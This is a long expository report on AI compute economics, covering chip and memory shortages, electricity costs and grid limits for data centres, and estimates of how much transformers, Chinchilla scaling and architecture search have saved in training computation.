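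High-bandwidth memory is also hard to make, because a manufacturer has to stack thin memory chips, sometimes a dozen or more, and join them with vertical connections. If each layer survives the process 99% of the time, a stack of 12 works only 89% of the time. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that a shortage of this memory developed over about six months and will probably last until at least the end of 2027.

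No law of physics causes either shortage, and manufacturers are spending heavily to end them. TSMC raised its 2026 investment budget to $62–64 billion, part of it for packaging plants. But new plants take years to build, and until they open, a better chip design can only reach customers with a place in the queue.

### The cost of owning a chip

An H100 uses electricity worth only about a tenth of its $30,000 purchase price, as Ho and colleagues estimated from 2023 prices. Running at its full 700 watts for five years, the chip uses

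0.7 kW × 43,800 hours ≈ 30,700 kWh

At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, about what industrial customers in the United States paid in 2023, that costs roughly $3,000. The balance changes if chips become cheaper but no more efficient:

| Price of the chip | Electricity over five years | Total | Electricity's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $3,000 | $33,000 | 9% |
| $3,000 | $3,000 | $6,000 | 50% |
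| $300 | $3,000 | $3,300 | 91% |

A tenfold fall in the price of the chip makes computing only 5.5 times cheaper, and even free chips would make it 11 times cheaper. Energy efficiency also becomes far more valuable as chips get cheaper. Halving the electricity per FLOP saves less than 5% of the total cost in the first row and 25% in the second.

Ho and colleagues note that the cost of electricity is already becoming comparable to the cost of manufacturing a chip, excluding the seller's profit. If strong competition forced NVIDIA to sell its chips near cost, electricity could quickly become a large part of the total cost of buying and running them, even without new technology.

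The simple calculation also leaves out the power used by the rest of the data centre. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* attributes about 40% of an AI data centre's power to GPUs and the rest to other server parts, networking, cooling and losses. On that basis, the H100 accounts for about 1,750 watts, which raises its five-year electricity bill to $7,700. A tenfold fall in the chip's price would then make computing only about 3.5 times cheaper, before counting the cost of the other equipment.

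Electricity's share of the cost is already growing. A Rubin GPU at its default settings of 1,800 to 2,300 watts would use $7,900 to $10,000 of electricity in five years. That is 13% to 15% of the total when added to the GPU's estimated price, compared with 9% for the H100.

The physical limit on efficiency eventually limits how much computation a dollar can buy. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 10 kilowatt-hours of electricity, or 36 million joules. That is enough for about 5 × 10¹⁹ FP16 operations at the H100's efficiency, and about 10²² at Ho and colleagues' bound for CMOS. An H100 bought at the 2023 price performs about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, so the ceiling set by the CMOS bound is roughly 2,000 times higher. That ceiling would change with the price of electricity.

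### How much electricity data centres will need

A data centre gains little from cheap electricity if it cannot get a grid connection. The IEA reports that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, 17% more than the year before, while consumption at centres built for AI grew 50%. In its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, the agency projects a total of 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). AI centres account for about three quarters of the increase. An earlier IEA report from 2026 projected 950 terawatt-hours, about 3% of the world's electricity.

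Doubling in five years means growth of about 16% a year, slightly slower than in 2025. The IEA expects shortages of packaging, memory and power equipment to persist in the coming years, and the projection would be higher without them.

Efficiency gains make such forecasts uncertain. The IEA estimates that the energy used for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. But generating video, reasoning at length or running long agentic tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer, so a shift towards these uses could cancel several years of savings.

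Planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than local grids can supply, and the IEA doesn't expect developers to build them all. Transmission lines are especially slow to build. TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* reports that a renewable power project takes one to five years and the lines take three to five times as long. According to Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (2026), queues for grid connections are at record levels and data centres will account for about half of the growth in US electricity demand this decade.

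Some developers are building their own gas-fired power stations next to their data centres. The IEA calculates that they need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses, because they have no grid backup when a turbine fails or demand jumps. Gas turbines are scarce after orders rose 70% in 2025. About a fifth of the US projects that the agency tracks by satellite have started clearing land or building. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts worldwide by 2030.

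### Is power really the bottleneck?

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (December 2025) argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. *The real bottleneck*, in the newsletter fullmetalresearcher, draws on Epoch AI's work and argues that this is because companies that have spent enormous sums on chips will pay extra for reliable electricity.

With its price spread over five years, an H100 costs $6,000 a year, and its electricity costs $600. Paying three times the normal price for power would raise the yearly cost from $6,600 to $7,800, or 18%. Leaving the chip idle for a year while waiting for the grid would waste $6,000. An owner should therefore accept gas turbines, batteries or other expensive sources if they let the chip start sooner.

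Developers can also train one model across several data centres, so that no single town has to supply all the power. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a method in which each site processes part of a batch of training data and works out how the weights should change. The sites then exchange and combine their results before starting the next batch. Google trained Gemini 2.5 this way across several nearby buildings, and NVIDIA tested the method on a model with 340 billion weights at two sites 1,000 kilometres apart.

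Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expects the US AI sector to need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028 and says the country's energy system isn't equipped for such growth. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* reports that Morgan Stanley expects US data centres to be about 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028. If all buyers are willing to pay for turbines, their willingness doesn't shorten the queue.

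Data centre construction so far supports Epoch AI's position. Its *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single AI data centre has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. Power has therefore grown about 2.3 times a year and computing about 3.3 times, with more efficient chips accounting for the remaining factor of about 1.4. Most of the growth came from using more electricity, and it will be hard to sustain if the pessimists are right about the grid.

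### Horinger and Colossus 2

China is a test case for building AI where power is plentiful but good chips are scarce. Fortune (2025) reported that Rui Ma, who follows China's technology industry, toured its AI centres in 2025 and found that people there took the energy supply for granted. In Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, electricity costs about 0.358 yuan (5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, less than half the price in Beijing, according to Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026). Builders there typically finish a data centre in 12 to 18 months, compared with 18 to 24 in the United States. US export rules keep NVIDIA's most advanced chips out of China.

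Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, has built one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, uses 170 megawatts for its computers and cost $6.4 billion. Its estimated computing capacity is about 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

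Epoch AI worked this out mostly from satellite images, using the size and number of the cooling units to estimate how much heat they can remove and therefore roughly how much power the site uses. It then estimated the chips from Huawei's sales and compared the result with the capacity of the site's electrical substation (304 megawatts) and its backup generators (230 megawatts), as Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* describes. The method could easily be off by a fair amount, but only a very large error could account for a 14-fold gap.

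NVIDIA's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's, according to an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis cited by Xataka. With equal power, a Chinese data centre would do about 40% as much computing as an American one. This difference in efficiency explains only a small part of the gap. The remaining factor of almost six implies that Colossus 2 also uses about six times as much power, if most of its chips are new.

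Energy costs can't explain why Horinger is so small. If Huawei pays about half the American price for electricity and uses 2.5 times as much, its bill for the same computation is only about 25% higher. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has similarly argued that China could use four or ten times as many chips because its energy is practically free. ChinaTalk's *Not All Compute is Created Equal* replies that China makes fewer and worse AI chips than the United States, so it has no surplus to link together.

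Manufacturing is the likelier cause. Heffernan cites an estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that 26% of the 7 nm chips from SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, work, compared with 90% of TSMC's. SMIC would have to process about 3.5 times as many wafers to produce the same number of working chips. Memory is even scarcer. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, NVIDIA's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold. Multiplying the two ratios puts the total computing power of NVIDIA's output at roughly 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028.

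Horinger is growing nevertheless, and Epoch AI expects it to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s and 351 megawatts in early 2028. Its power would rise 2.1-fold but its computing capacity only 1.7-fold, so it would do less computation per watt. Few American operators could expand that way.

### How fast spending can grow

American companies have the chips, but cost is increasingly a problem for them. The IEA reports that the largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025 and expects this to rise 75% in 2026, to over $700 billion. Five of these companies together now invest more than the world spends on producing oil and natural gas.

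Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash their businesses generate in the third quarter of 2026. They can borrow the difference for a time, and an Epoch AI study of Anthropic's expansion found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to it. But another four years of 75% growth would bring spending to about $6.6 trillion a year in 2030, more than 5% of current world output. The IEA expects a total of about $4 trillion of additional investment by 2030, including power equipment, so its forecast assumes much slower growth.

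Electricity sets a similar limit on total computing. The IEA expects electricity consumption at AI data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030. If chips also become 30% more energy-efficient each year, a 3.7-fold gain over five years, these centres could do about 11 times as much computing. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the computation used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, a rate that would multiply it by more than 1,000 in five years.

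The largest training runs use only a small part of the world's AI computing, so they could grow faster than the total for a few years by taking a larger share. After that, developers would need far more electricity than the IEA expects, much more efficient chips, or methods that reach the same result with less computation.

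## How much past changes of architecture saved

Researchers have estimated how much computation better methods saved, using records of published models and also experiments that train old and new designs under the same conditions. Their estimates for language models range from less than 10-fold to 22,000-fold over about a decade. Much of the difference comes from the size of the training runs, because some improvements save more in larger runs.

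### Compute-equivalent gain

If an old design needs 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach some score and a new one needs 2 × 10²⁰, the new design has a compute-equivalent gain of 3. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) lets the gain vary with C, the FLOP the old method uses. The new method reaches the same performance with C ÷ f(C) FLOP, where f(C) is the gain.

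For language models, performance usually means the loss, a score for how badly the model predicts the next token. No model can predict text perfectly, so the loss has a floor. Experiments find that the part of the loss above the floor falls as a power of the training computation:

old method: loss above floor = A × C^(−a)

new method: loss above floor = B × C′^(−b)

The exponents a and b describe how quickly extra computation pays off. Setting the two losses equal gives the computation C′ that the new method needs, and dividing C by C′ gives the gain:

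gain = C ÷ C′ = (A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

If a and b are equal, the exponent of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If b is larger than a, the gain grows with scale as long as both formulas hold.

Gundlach and his co-authors fitted a = 0.067 for the LSTM, the main type of language model before the transformer, and b = 0.093 for a modern transformer. Doubling the computation therefore cuts the loss above the floor by 4.5% for the LSTM and 6.2% for the transformer. The gain grows as C^0.28, so it rises 3.6-fold whenever computation rises 100-fold. With their fitted constants, A = 39.7 and B = 86.2, the formula gives:

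| LSTM's computation (FLOP) | Transformer's computation for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7 |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.9 × 10¹⁶ | 26 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 94 |
| 10²² | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ | 340 |

The gain is much larger, about 3,200, if the transformer is the model that uses 10²² FLOP, because an LSTM would then need about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it. Both gains come from the same fits, so a gain "at 10²² FLOP" is ambiguous unless we know which model used that much.

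### Estimates from historical records

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) compares the FLOP needed to train image-recognition networks to the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that began the current wave of interest in neural networks. That accuracy was 79.1% on a standard set of labelled photographs. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. Over the same seven years, Moore's law would have made computation about 11 times cheaper.

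EfficientNet-b0, which its designers found partly by automated search, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images than AlexNet and half as many FLOP per pass, a 44-fold saving overall. That figure depends partly on how long AlexNet was trained. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the saving would have been 30-fold.

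The choice of accuracy target matters even more. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimates that, on a stricter measure of accuracy, the computation needed to reach 60% halved every 7.7 months, while the computation needed to reach 88% halved every 0.67 months. Gains that grow with scale would produce this pattern, since harder targets take larger training runs. The estimate for 88% may also be noisy, because only the most recent top networks reach that level.

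*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate for language models. It collected test results for 231 models published between 2012 and 2023 and fitted a formula in which each model's loss depends on its number of weights, its amount of training data and its publication date, which stands for better methods. It found that the computation needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

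Ho and his co-authors extrapolated these rates from 2014 to 2023 and got a total gain of about 22,000-fold. The ends of their interval would give about 190-fold and 17 million-fold. They call the extrapolation naive and point out that no gain they observed in their data reached even 10,000-fold. They also estimate that the computation used to train models grew about a million-fold over the same period, so more computation contributed more than better methods did.

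*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) questions the assumption that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Developers with better methods may train on less data, because they can already beat their competitors. The formula would then credit too little of the progress to data and too much to the passage of time. If developers with better methods use more data, the formula would credit too much to data and too little to time.

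Some evidence suggests that the estimate is too high. Ho and colleagues' formula uses an exponent of about 0.04 for data, while controlled experiments give about 0.37. The formula divides by this exponent to get the rate of progress, so an exponent nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high.

Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate. Because the correction applies to the yearly rate, it would reduce a 22,000-fold total to its ninth root, about 3-fold. That is less than controlled experiments find for the transformer alone, so the full correction is probably too large. Ho and his co-authors instead attribute the low exponent to the small size of most models in their data.

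### Removing one component at a time

Experiments can separate the effects of individual improvements, which is hard to do from historical records. In experiments published in November 2025 and since revised, Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million weights, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss.

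| Modern component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling numbers before each block (pre-normalisation) | Rescaling them after each block | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a method for adjusting weights | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler rescaling formula | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
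| Newer schedule for the size of weight adjustments | Older schedule | under 1.05 |

Multiplying the gains from all the changes except AdamW predicts that a modern transformer is 3.55 times as efficient as an early one. When the researchers reversed those changes together, they measured a gain of only 1.33 times. Multiplication also predicted that the modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9. Nearly all of this shortfall comes from the small changes, since the step from the LSTM to the early transformer accounts for a factor of about 6 in both the predicted and measured figures.

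Gundlach and his co-authors suspect that old components work badly inside modern designs. An older way of encoding position, for instance, may hurt a modern transformer more than it hurt the early transformers built around it. Removing components one at a time would then overstate what each has contributed.

The size of the shortfall depends on the method, however. The 1.33 comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes. Comparing individual training runs gives 2.7, much closer to 3.55, and a 5.9-fold gain over the LSTM. The total gain is below 10-fold at this small scale with either method.

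### From LSTMs to transformers

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text one token at a time and, instead of using attention, updates a store of numbers that summarises what it has read.

To see how the difference changes with scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on text from the web. They tuned the size of the weight adjustments for each type of model, assumed a loss floor of 1.9, and fitted power laws to the best results at each level of computation.

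The transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at a loss of 3.4 above the floor and 29-fold at 2.5 above it. Extended to the computation typical of 2017, when the transformer appeared, the fits give 77-fold. Hernandez and Brown had found a similar 61-fold gain in machine translation between a 2014 model and the transformer. (Gundlach and his co-authors credit a 60-fold estimate to Ho and colleagues, who quote the translation result but whose own estimate is 7.2-fold, with a range of 3.3 to 45.7.)

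None of the smaller changes had a similar effect. The exponent was 0.089 for the early transformer and 0.093 for the modern one, so several years of refinements hardly changed how quickly performance improved with extra computation. Replacing AdamW with plain gradient descent also left the exponent almost unchanged.

### Reconstructing the historical gain

Gundlach and his co-authors extended their results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the typical computation used to train notable models in 2023. They also included a change in training recipe that, like the earlier changes, saves more at larger scales. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token of training data, so a developer with a fixed amount of computation has to choose between a larger model and more data.

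In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised using most of any extra computation to train larger models. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that developers should increase model size and training data about equally, a recipe that became known as Chinchilla, after a model they trained. The two recipes perform about equally well at 10²⁰ FLOP, but Chinchilla reduces the computation needed for the same performance 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and about 18-fold at 10²⁴ FLOP.

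| Change | Gain at 2023 computation | Share of the total in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer (Kaplan recipe) | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan recipe to Chinchilla recipe | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture-of-experts and smaller changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| All changes | 3,360 | 100% |

The two changes that depend on scale multiply to a gain of 352 × 3.7 ≈ 1,300. Including the rest gives 1,300 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400, which matches the total of 3,360 apart from rounding. Because gains multiply, their shares have to be compared in logarithms. The two scale-dependent changes account for log₁₀ 1,300 ÷ log₁₀ 3,360 = 3.11 ÷ 3.53 ≈ 88% of the total. Only the step from the LSTM to the transformer is a change of architecture.

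The total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate and very uncertain. Changing the gap between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by up to 25% in either direction, while keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, gives totals from 485 to 35,860.

The total also assumes that the transformer, not the LSTM, uses 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. An LSTM would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it, roughly 100 million times as much as the largest LSTM run in the experiments used. If the LSTM uses 1.3 × 10²² FLOP instead, the same fits give a gain of about 230, rather than 1,300, for the two scale-dependent changes.

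The original version of the paper gave a total of 21,400, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. That total seemed to confirm the 22,000-fold estimate. The original version extended the comparison to about 10²³ FLOP. Extending the revised fits equally far would raise their total about fourfold, which accounts for much of the difference between the two versions.

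### Advances that depend on compute

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already divided improvements into compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large training runs, and compute-independent ones, which help at every scale. They estimated from published papers that, among the compute-dependent improvements, the transformer gave a 20 to 50-fold gain, mixture-of-experts 7 to 11-fold, and sparse attention, which processes each token using only some of the earlier ones, 5 to 7-fold. Rotary encoding and layer normalisation, which are compute-independent, gave about 1.7-fold each.

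They then tested several changes by training two sizes of a small GPT-2-style transformer for 50,000 steps. A value below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

| Change | About 50 million weights | About 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention (a faster way to compute attention) | 3.48 | 1.80 |
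| Multi-query attention (heads share stored data) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The two compute-dependent changes did much better on the larger model, but they did not beat the baseline at either size. This is the expected trend, but the experiment was too small for these changes to help. The gains from the supposedly compute-independent changes fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. With only two sizes and one training length, it is hard to tell whether that decline would continue.

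Sanderson and colleagues conclude that restricting access to chips would not stop progress, because some improvements work at any scale, while Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing could slow progress substantially. These conclusions are compatible because both groups find that the largest gains need large amounts of computation.

Compute-equivalent gain leaves out improvements that save time or energy without reducing FLOP. FlashAttention's gain is about 1 because it does almost the same arithmetic, but it cut the training time of Sanderson and colleagues' larger model from 484 minutes to 320 by moving less data between the chip and its memory. The measure also leaves out the transformer's advantage of letting a chip process all the tokens of a training passage in parallel, where an LSTM has to process them one at a time.

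### Small models and missing data

Gundlach and his co-authors ran tiny experiments, using eight GPUs for three days. Their component tests shared a target loss of 5.3, at which a model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 200 equally likely tokens.

Anson Ho, who led the 22,000-fold study, writes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the original paper extrapolated "heroically" over five orders of magnitude. The slope measured in small runs may not hold in large ones. He still thinks the case for scale-dependent gains is fairly strong, partly because researchers already had evidence that some architectures scale better than others.

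The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years working out how to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM might have narrowed the gap. But they trained on passages of only 128 tokens, and transformers probably gain more from longer ones.

*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) compares plain transformers with modified ones after tuning the training recipe separately for each architecture. The best modification had a better scaling exponent, and its gain grew with scale, reaching 1.55-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP. This is good evidence that architecture can change the exponent at larger scales, although the gain is far smaller than the one from replacing LSTMs with transformers.

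Mixture-of-experts may also belong with the scale-dependent changes. Gundlach and his co-authors gave it a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with scale. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP, and the other a 20-fold gain at only 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ widely, but either would raise the share of progress that depended on scale.

Better training data could account for much of the remaining progress. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a post from September 2026, compares models trained with the published recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. It scores them on ten question-answering tests instead of loss, because losses on different datasets are not comparable. Newer data gave a 12-fold gain, and newer model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain.

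Together, the 2025 data and recipe gave a 1.57-fold gain a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold, so combining improvements measured one by one overstates the total here too. Careful data selection may matter less in very large models, which can learn from more of their training data. The researchers also expect some model improvements to matter more at larger scales, including those that mainly keep large training runs stable.

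All these experiments leave out post-training, in which developers teach a trained model to follow instructions and reason through problems. Gundlach and his co-authors cite an estimate that early reasoning models improved as much as they would have with 10 times more training computation, but these models also use much more computation per answer.

Epoch AI guesses that better methods of all kinds, including data and post-training, now cut the computation needed for a given capability about 10-fold a year, with a range of 2- to 50-fold. At 10-fold a year, the computation needed would have fallen a million-fold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models have fairly similar architectures. Architecture therefore probably explains only a small part of such a rate.

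### If computation had stopped growing

Switching from LSTMs to transformers saved far more computation than it would have if training runs had not been growing. In the original version of their paper, Gundlach and his co-authors estimated that better methods gave a 21,400-fold gain between 2017 and 2025. Forethought notes that the same methods would have given only a 155-fold gain if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. In the revised version of the paper, the gain over about a decade is roughly 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would have given over ten years.

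The transformer was therefore less of a substitute for better hardware than the 22,000-fold figure suggests. It made additional computation more useful, and developers got that computation from faster chips and from buying more of them. At a fixed small scale, it still cut the computation needed about sixfold, but a developer can get that reduction only once.

The choice of baseline can make a one-time gain look like continuing progress. Compared with LSTMs, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers improves by about 63% a year, because the advantage of transformers over LSTMs grows with training computation. The same series shows no improvement over ordinary transformers after the initial twofold gain. The 63% assumes that training computation grows 4.1-fold a year. If it grew only 30% a year, roughly the rate at which chips have become more energy-efficient, the yearly improvement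 over LSTMs would be about 10%.

New architectures might still help when computation stops growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have developed methods that work best at large scale because they expected computing budgets to grow. If budgets stopped growing, researchers might look for methods that save computation at a fixed scale instead. Forethought adds that the improvements available at today's scale could be quite different from those found in the past, because training runs are now much larger.

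Finding such improvements also takes computation, because a change that helps large models may look useless in a test on a small model. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiment, sparse attention almost doubled the computation that the smaller model needed. A developer who had tested it only at that size would probably have dropped it.

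## What automated architecture search has found

Automated search has produced fast image-recognition networks for phones, small language models that generate text quickly, and better low-level code for AI chips. No published search has found anything as important as the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Controlled tests show that much of the improvement in early papers came from how researchers trained the networks and which designs they let the program consider.

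### How a search works

Every architecture search has a space of possible networks, a strategy for exploring it and a way to estimate each network's performance. In the most popular spaces, the program designs only a cell, a small group of connected operations, and stacks copies of it to build the full network. One widely used space offers eight operations for each connection inside a cell and contains about 10¹⁸ networks. White, Safari and colleagues (2023) explain in *Neural Architecture Search: Insights from 1000 Papers* that a cell that does well on small images usually also works on large ones if researchers stack more copies. But the program can't change anything outside the cell, so it is unlikely to discover a very different kind of network.

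Testing the candidates usually takes the most computing time. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, estimated the GPU time per candidate on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Training one network fully took about 4 hours. Dropping weak candidates early cut the average to 19 minutes, and sharing weights among candidates cut it to less than a minute.

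Estimates that take less compute are less reliable. Li and Talwalkar trained four candidate networks from scratch and compared them after 100 and 600 passes through the data. The network with the lowest error after 100 passes had the highest error after 600.

### From thousands of GPU-days to a few

Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google revived interest in architecture search in 2017 using reinforcement learning. In their method, a controller network generates a design one component at a time. The program trains that design, measures its accuracy, and adjusts the controller to favour choices that led to high accuracy. Zoph and Le used 800 GPUs for two weeks, or about 11,000 GPU-days.

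Evolutionary search keeps a population of networks. At each step it picks a good one from a random sample, changes one of its operations or connections, trains the new network and adds it to the population. A successful version, regularised evolution, then removes the oldest network, even if that network is the best. A design therefore lasts only if its descendants also do well. White and colleagues report that regularised evolution beat reinforcement learning in a direct comparison.

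Both methods originally trained every candidate separately. Weight sharing avoids this by training one large network, called a supernetwork, that contains all the candidates. To test a candidate, the program uses only that candidate's parts of the supernetwork. ENAS, an early weight-sharing method, still used reinforcement learning to choose the candidates.

Differentiable search, introduced by a method called DARTS, removes the separate choices altogether. Wherever the network could use one of eight operations, it computes all eight and mixes the results:

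output = p₁ × operation₁(x) + p₂ × operation₂(x) + … + p₈ × operation₈(x)

The shares p add up to 1. Training adjusts them along with the weights, and at the end DARTS keeps the operation with the largest share in each place. Computing every operation takes a lot of memory, so DARTS searches with a network of 8 cells and then builds the final network from 20.

Li and Talwalkar collected the following costs and CIFAR-10 errors. They ran the last three searches themselves.

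| Method | Search strategy | Search cost (GPU-days) | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-A | Reinforcement learning | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| AmoebaNet-B | Evolution | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| ENAS | Reinforcement learning with shared weights | 6 | 2.91% |
| DARTS | Differentiable | 10 | 2.78% |
| Random search | Random choice with shared weights | 9.7 | 2.85% |
| Random search | Random choice with early stopping | 9 | 3.03% |

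The compute needed for search fell roughly 300-fold within a few years, while the error rose by only a few tenths of a point. But the first two methods searched a different space from the others, so the table does not show how much accuracy was lost by using less compute. The ENAS figure is also a best result, while the others are averages.

### Searching for speed on a real device

A network with fewer FLOP is not always faster, so hardware-aware search measures speed on the device itself and includes it in the score. *MnasNet* (2018) ran every candidate on real phones and looked for the network m with the highest value of

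accuracy(m) × (latency(m) ÷ T)^w

Latency is the time the phone takes to process one image, T is the target time, and w is a negative number that sets the penalty for slowness. The researchers had noticed that doubling the latency usually raises accuracy by about 5% in relative terms. For a network with twice the latency and 5% higher accuracy to score the same as the original, 1.05 × 2^w has to equal 1, which makes w about −0.07.

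If the target is 80 milliseconds, a network that reaches 75% accuracy in exactly that time scores 0.750. A network that reaches 76% in 100 milliseconds scores 0.76 × 1.25^(−0.07) ≈ 0.748, and would need about 76.2% accuracy to tie. With w = −1 for networks over the target, the slower network would score only 0.61, and the search would hardly ever accept a network that missed the target.

*A Survey of Modern Deep Learning based Object Detection Models* (2021) reports that the resulting network was more accurate and almost twice as fast as MobileNetV2, a leading hand-designed network for phones. The survey also calls the cost of the search astronomical. A similar search that optimized for FLOP instead of latency produced EfficientNet-b0, the network that gave Hernandez and Brown their 44-fold saving over AlexNet.

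The same formula works for energy if researchers replace latency with joules per image. Developers could then search directly for designs that produce more results per joule, although the best design for one chip may not be the best for another. *LLMForge* (2026) extends hardware-aware search to small language models and several kinds of device.

### How well random choice does

To find out how much the search strategies themselves contributed, Li and Talwalkar gave random search about the same computing time as DARTS, enough to try more than 700 networks on CIFAR-10 with early stopping. Earlier papers had compared their methods with only a few random networks, sometimes just one.

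Penn Treebank, a standard language test, scores models by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. Random search with early stopping reached 56.4, against the published 56.3 for ENAS. Random search with shared weights reached 55.5, better than the published 55.7 for DARTS, but a second run of the same search reached only 56.5. The two runs therefore differed more than the methods did. A recurrent network designed by people had already reached 54.4.

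Random search compared less favourably on CIFAR-10. With early stopping, it matched ENAS only in the best of ten training runs, and its average error was 3.03%, against 2.78% for DARTS. Even so, DARTS's advantage over random search was about half as large as earlier papers had suggested.

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, tested eight search methods on five image datasets. For each method, they trained eight networks it had found and eight random networks from the same search space, using the same training protocol. The searched networks did worse than the random ones in 13 of the 40 comparisons. On CIFAR-10, the largest improvement over random networks was 0.69 percentage points.

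Yang and colleagues then varied only the training protocol for eight random networks, which changed accuracy by more than 3 percentage points. The best protocol added altered copies of the images, trained for 1,500 passes through the training data instead of 600, and made the networks wider. Width is part of the architecture, so the 3 points slightly overstate the effect of training alone. With this protocol, the best of the eight random networks reached 98.15%, only 0.25 points below the best published result.

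Random networks did so well because people had designed a search space with hardly any bad networks in it, which left little for a search to improve. Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random networks from the DARTS space, and all scored between 96.18% and 97.56%. When they replaced the set of operations with a deliberately worse one, the average fell by only 0.18 points.

Chance also affects the ranking. Training the same 32 networks again from different random starting weights changed their accuracy by 0.13 points on average and changed their order considerably. A search that trains each candidate once will therefore often pick a network that scored well by chance over a better one.

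### What ten times more trials buy

If a program tries k random designs, the best should be in roughly the top 100/k per cent of the space. A hundred trials should reach the top 1%, and a thousand the top 0.1%. How much that improves the result depends on how much the designs differ. The 214 random networks had an average accuracy of 97.03% and a standard deviation of 0.23 points. If the whole space follows a bell curve with those values, the best designs would score about as follows:

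| Random trials | Expected position | Accuracy at that position |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Top 10% | 97.32% |
| 100 | Top 1% | 97.57% |
| 1,000 | Top 0.1% | 97.74% |
| 10,000 | Top 0.01% | 97.89% |

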